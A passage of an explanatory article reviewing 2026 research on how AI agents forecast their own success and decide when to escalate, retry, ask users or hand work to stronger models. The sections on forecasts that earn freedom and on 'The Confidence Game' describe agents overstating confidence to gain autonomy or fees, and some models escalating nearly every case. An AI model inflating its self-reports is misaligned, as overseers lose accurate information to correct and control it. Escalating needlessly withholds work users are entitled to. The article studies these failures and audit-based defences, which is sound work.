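| Corrected, AUROC 0.58 | 0 | −10 |
| Corrected, AUROC 0.85 | 40 | +14 |
| Perfect | 35 | +28.5 |

In the third row, 30 of the 35 successes are among the 40 repairs with higher forecasts. The correction in the second row saves 20 points, but the engineer could have saved as much by looking up the agent's success rate and taking the work away from it. She gains from using the agent only if the forecasts rank the repairs better.

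### Whether models follow the rule

Even an agent with good forecasts might not act on them. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on real human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest canceled, a lender approved a loan or a viewer preferred one movie to another. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. The prompt usually stated how accurate a simple statistical rule had been on similar cases. By varying that accuracy, the researchers found the level at which each model escalated half the time.

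This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so they would escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how often its agents escalate.

The researchers also left out the stated accuracy and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some comments it judged for toxicity, so correcting its average would not have fixed either error.

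They then set the penalty for an error (*L*) at four times the penalty for escalating (*E*). Success earns no separate reward, so the threshold is 1 − *E*/*L*, or 75%. The table shows the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Prompt, with accuracy stated | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
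| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen to write out the expected cost raised the figure to almost 100%, even for movies, which were not in its training data. But the prompt still supplied the odds. Without them, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and followed the rule only 48% to 68% of the time at this cost ratio. The training taught it to do the arithmetic, which a line of ordinary code could do, but not how to forecast.

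*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) took the decision to defer or escalate away from the model. The experiment gave 16 models two-part tasks, with each part in a different subject, such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and called a subject weak if the model scored below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak subjects that the model answered on its own and got wrong.

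| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about weak subjects | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| External program sends weak subjects elsewhere | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that the models have some information about their weaknesses but don't act on it. The second row supports this, since the scores alone changed nothing. The fall to 0.143 is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts only failures in weak subjects and the program was designed to remove those subjects. The same problem affects a comparison in which routing by subject left no confident failures, while a confidence threshold that escalated equally often left a confident-failure rate of 31.7%.

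The models got about 36% of the parts they kept right with no information and 46% with the external program, so the program did pick out some of the failures. Overall success also rose, from 37% to 47%, when the escalated parts went to a helper that was right about half the time. But sending a random half of the parts to the same helper would have raised it to about 44%, so most of that gain came from the better helper. Nearly 39% of the escalations were unnecessary, because the model would have succeeded alone.

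*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which holds the answers fixed and changes only how the choice between them is made. Models could keep their own answer or consult an expert model. An external rule that chose whichever answer had the higher expected score gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. This supports Wang's conclusion that choosing when to get help is a separate weakness, which software around the model can partly correct.

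### Trying again and asking the user

Instead of escalating after a doubtful forecast, an agent can try again, which uses computing time but nobody's attention. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked models for one forecast before each problem and another after each attempt. Of nine models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met their standards for both ranking and calibration in both forecasts. A small classifier, trained on 100 problems, used Sonnet's two forecasts to decide whether to accept an answer or make another attempt. When there were several attempts, a separate model call chose among them without access to the forecasts.

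On 1,859 science, coding and visual problems, this raised Sonnet's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% and the cost per problem from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them cost $1.42 per problem and reached 53.7%. Nearly all the benefit came on problems where Sonnet had low confidence, where accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. On high-confidence problems, accuracy slipped from 67% to 64%, so the method did not help with the third of confident answers that were wrong at the start.

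It's also unclear how much the forecasts contributed. In a test on 100 problems, the full method got 47.0% right (95% interval 37% to 57%), while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts got 45.7% right.

Sometimes another attempt can't help because the user left something out. If a user reports a bug without specifying which of two login services is broken, the agent may be sure of its repair and still fix the wrong one. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state two numbers at each step, their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. If that uncertainty reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them with a detail removed.

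Matsnev scored the questions with F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. Asking for a separate number for the user's request raised F1 by an average of 0.28 over a prompt that asked only for confidence. F1 was still low, averaging 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, while an agent that asked about every task would have scored about 0.67. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests.

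With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's confidence at its last step had AUROCs of 0.86 on ordinary shopping tasks and 0.85 on household tasks. However, it was overconfident across all the prompts and tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Applying a threshold directly to its confidence would therefore accept far too many failures, but recalibrating it on past outcomes could make it useful for shopping and household tasks. Recalibration would not make it useful on realistic copies of 11 websites, where the same confidence had an AUROC of 0.42.

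Asking an agent for more self-assessment may also lower its task success. Average success was 28.6% with the simplest prompt, 27.8% when the agent also saw its earlier confidence, and 27.0% with the second number added. Matsnev attributes the decline to reasoning spent on uncertainty, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent that escalates at the start may give away work it could have done, while one that waits until the end has already used the tokens for a full attempt. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the timing as an optimal stopping problem, in which each further step uses resources but also brings evidence. If success brings no separate gain, the threshold at the last step is *q* − *E*/*L*. Earlier in the run, the agent has a reason to hand over sooner, because the remaining steps would use more resources,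 but also a reason to wait, because it may learn more.

Shaikh's experiment was simpler than the theory. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted 257 short Python tasks and could pass them to a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. Shaikh trained a predictor on the probabilities of the words the small model wrote, rather than asking it for a forecast, and used a fixed threshold to decide when to pass a task on. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone, and the large one solved 80.9%.

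Handing tasks to the large model partway through the small model's answer raised accuracy to 74.7%. The system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Escalating a random 37% would have reached about 69%, so the predictor added five or six points. To reach about 75%, the system used 30% fewer tokens than one that let the small model finish before deciding, though this treats tokens from the two models as equally expensive. The predictor was also less accurate early on, with an AUROC of 0.51 at the start of the answer and 0.76 at the end.

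The large model failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model had failed, but only 6 of the 160 that the small model had solved. For a task that the small model is going to fail, *q* is therefore 0.56, compared with 0.81 across all tasks. With *B* and *L* at 1 and *E* at 0.1, using 0.56 lowers the threshold from 0.76 to 0.51. An engineer who sets the threshold from the large model's overall success rate will escalate too many tasks that neither model can do.

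A model from another family might share fewer of these failures, but Shaikh tested only one pair. Switching families may help only modestly, because unrelated models also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If the bug report omits something essential, a stronger model cannot recover it, and only a person who knows the system can help.

Confident errors also limit how well self-forecasts can guide escalation. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failing runs the same warning signals as successful ones. When this applied to 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the share of tasks escalated also fell, from 47% to 37%. Changing the escalation threshold can't fix this, because no threshold can separate runs with the same signals.

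### When a forecast earns freedom

Once a forecast determines how much an agent may do alone, training can reward higher forecasts whether or not they are accurate. Suppose a developer rewards completed repairs and stops any run with a forecast below 0.45. Only runs that continue can receive the reward, so forecasts drift upward over many rounds of reinforcement learning, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone.

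Rewarding accurate forecasts as well, with the Brier-based reward that researchers already use in training, reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze an agent that gets both rewards:

average reward = −*w*_C(*r* − *p*)² + *w*_A × (chance of approval) × (task reward)

Here *r* is the stated forecast, *p* is the true chance, and the weights *w*_C and *w*_A set how much accuracy and autonomy count. (The formula leaves out a term that doesn't depend on *r*.) If the chance of approval equals the forecast and the task reward is 1, the agent earns the most reward by stating *p* + *w*_A/(2*w*_C). With *w*_C at 1 and *w*_A at 0.2, it overstates every chance by 10 percentage points, up to 100%.

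A fixed threshold concentrates the exaggeration on tasks whose true chance of success is just below it. An agent with a 35% chance of success loses only 0.01 in accuracy reward by stating 45%, so it gains from the false forecast if the reward for approval is any larger than that. If approval is worth 0.05, the agent does best to state 45% for every task with a true chance between about 23% and 45%. Below that range, the accuracy penalty outweighs the reward. The engineer most needs accurate forecasts for the tasks in this range, because their true chances are close enough to the threshold for small changes to matter.

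Lovén and colleagues prove that if some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable ability, the agent can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once, though it can be any two of these. One solution is to have a separate party make the forecast, one that gains nothing from approval. This is a reason to prefer an observer's forecast regardless of who has better information.

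Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can also do the task herself, which costs more but always succeeds. They prove that honest reporting isn't stable. If the user believes the agent is honest, she blames a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent can exaggerate without losing her trust.

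They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, such reports eliminate 68% of the gains from delegating. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood the agent's habits couldn't recover it. The setup gave the model an incentive to earn the fee, so the result shows how models behave under that incentive, not how often ordinary coding agents exaggerate.

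### Scoring forecasts on audited samples

A developer could check a random sample of forecasts against careful tests of the finished work, and reward or penalize the agent accordingly. These audits would reveal consistent exaggeration and provide new data for recalibration. The sample should include some tasks that the agent escalated. The agent could attempt these in a copy of the code where mistakes do no harm. Otherwise the developer would see outcomes only when the agent acts, as the user does in Arghal and colleagues' game, and would never learn which escalations were unnecessary.

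*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a scoring method of this kind. Its agents inflated their confidence when a higher number won them work. Audited scoring reduced this substantially once the agents had help calculating what each report would earn them. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the report, that agents don't plan ahead, and that the platform knows how much they gain from getting the work. It doesn't cover agents that collude or benefit in ways the platform can't see.

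The penalties also have to be large enough to make up for the forecasts that aren't audited. If the developer audits one forecast in ten, the expected penalty for stating 45% instead of 35% falls from 0.01 to 0.001, unless the penalty for each audited error is ten times as large. Small exaggerations also take a long time to detect. Detecting an exaggeration of 10 points takes roughly 100 audited forecasts, and detecting one of 5 points takes roughly 400, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the exaggeration.

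An honest agent can still be wrong, and audits don't give it the evidence it lacks. Audits may also be a poor guide to how accurate its forecasts are on unfamiliar work. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models were trained to forecast their own accuracy. Their confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to their training data, but on more distant questions it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. A company that audits only login repairs shouldn't assume its agent's forecasts will be as accurate on a database migration.

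### Self-report, observer or both

Relying on a self-report alone makes most sense when nobody has records of similar work, a mistake is easy to undo, and the agent has seen real evidence, such as errors from its own commands. It also suits incomplete requests, where the agent can resolve its doubt by asking the user a short question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that internal confidence signals influence whether models decline to answer factual questions, which gives some support for relying on those signals in simple cases. But answering a factual question is much simpler than a repair with dozens of steps, and an internal signal isn't the same as a stated forecast.

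An observer alone is the better choice when a company has many past runs to learn from, or when the agent's training may have rewarded confident reports. For an open-weight agent, the observer could be the predictor that Mammen and colleagues built from hidden states. For a closed agent, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) proposes a second model that reads the agent's context and proposed action, and uses its own word probabilities to score the action. The harness carries out actions with high scores and sends the others to a person. But an observer can also miss a bad run, especially early on, and running it takes extra compute at every step.

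Combining the two can beat either one, provided that somebody has measured how much the self-forecast adds. Suppose an observer gives the login repair a 50% chance. In past runs with similar observer forecasts, the agent stated at least 70% in 80% of its successes and 60% of its failures. By Bayes' rule:

| Agent's forecast | Calculation | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) | 57% |
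| Below 70% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) | 33% |

With the threshold at 0.45, the agent would act every time if only the observer's forecast were used. With the combined forecast, the repair goes to the engineer when the agent expresses doubt. The agent is confident so often that a confident report barely changes the estimate, but a doubtful one changes it a good deal.

An agent can get more freedom by giving a high forecast than a low one, so training would tend to encourage false confidence more than false doubt. A developer could therefore let a low self-forecast stop a run, but require outside evidence before letting a risky run continue. This rule would still give the agent some incentive to stop expressing doubt, so the developer would have to keep checking how often low forecasts are followed by failure.

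The harness should send those doubts to a person or a stronger model, because feeding them back to the agent could make its work worse. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested models with 7 to 15 billion parameters by inserting statements of low confidence into reasoning that was correct up to that point. The models abandoned sound work and became much less accurate.
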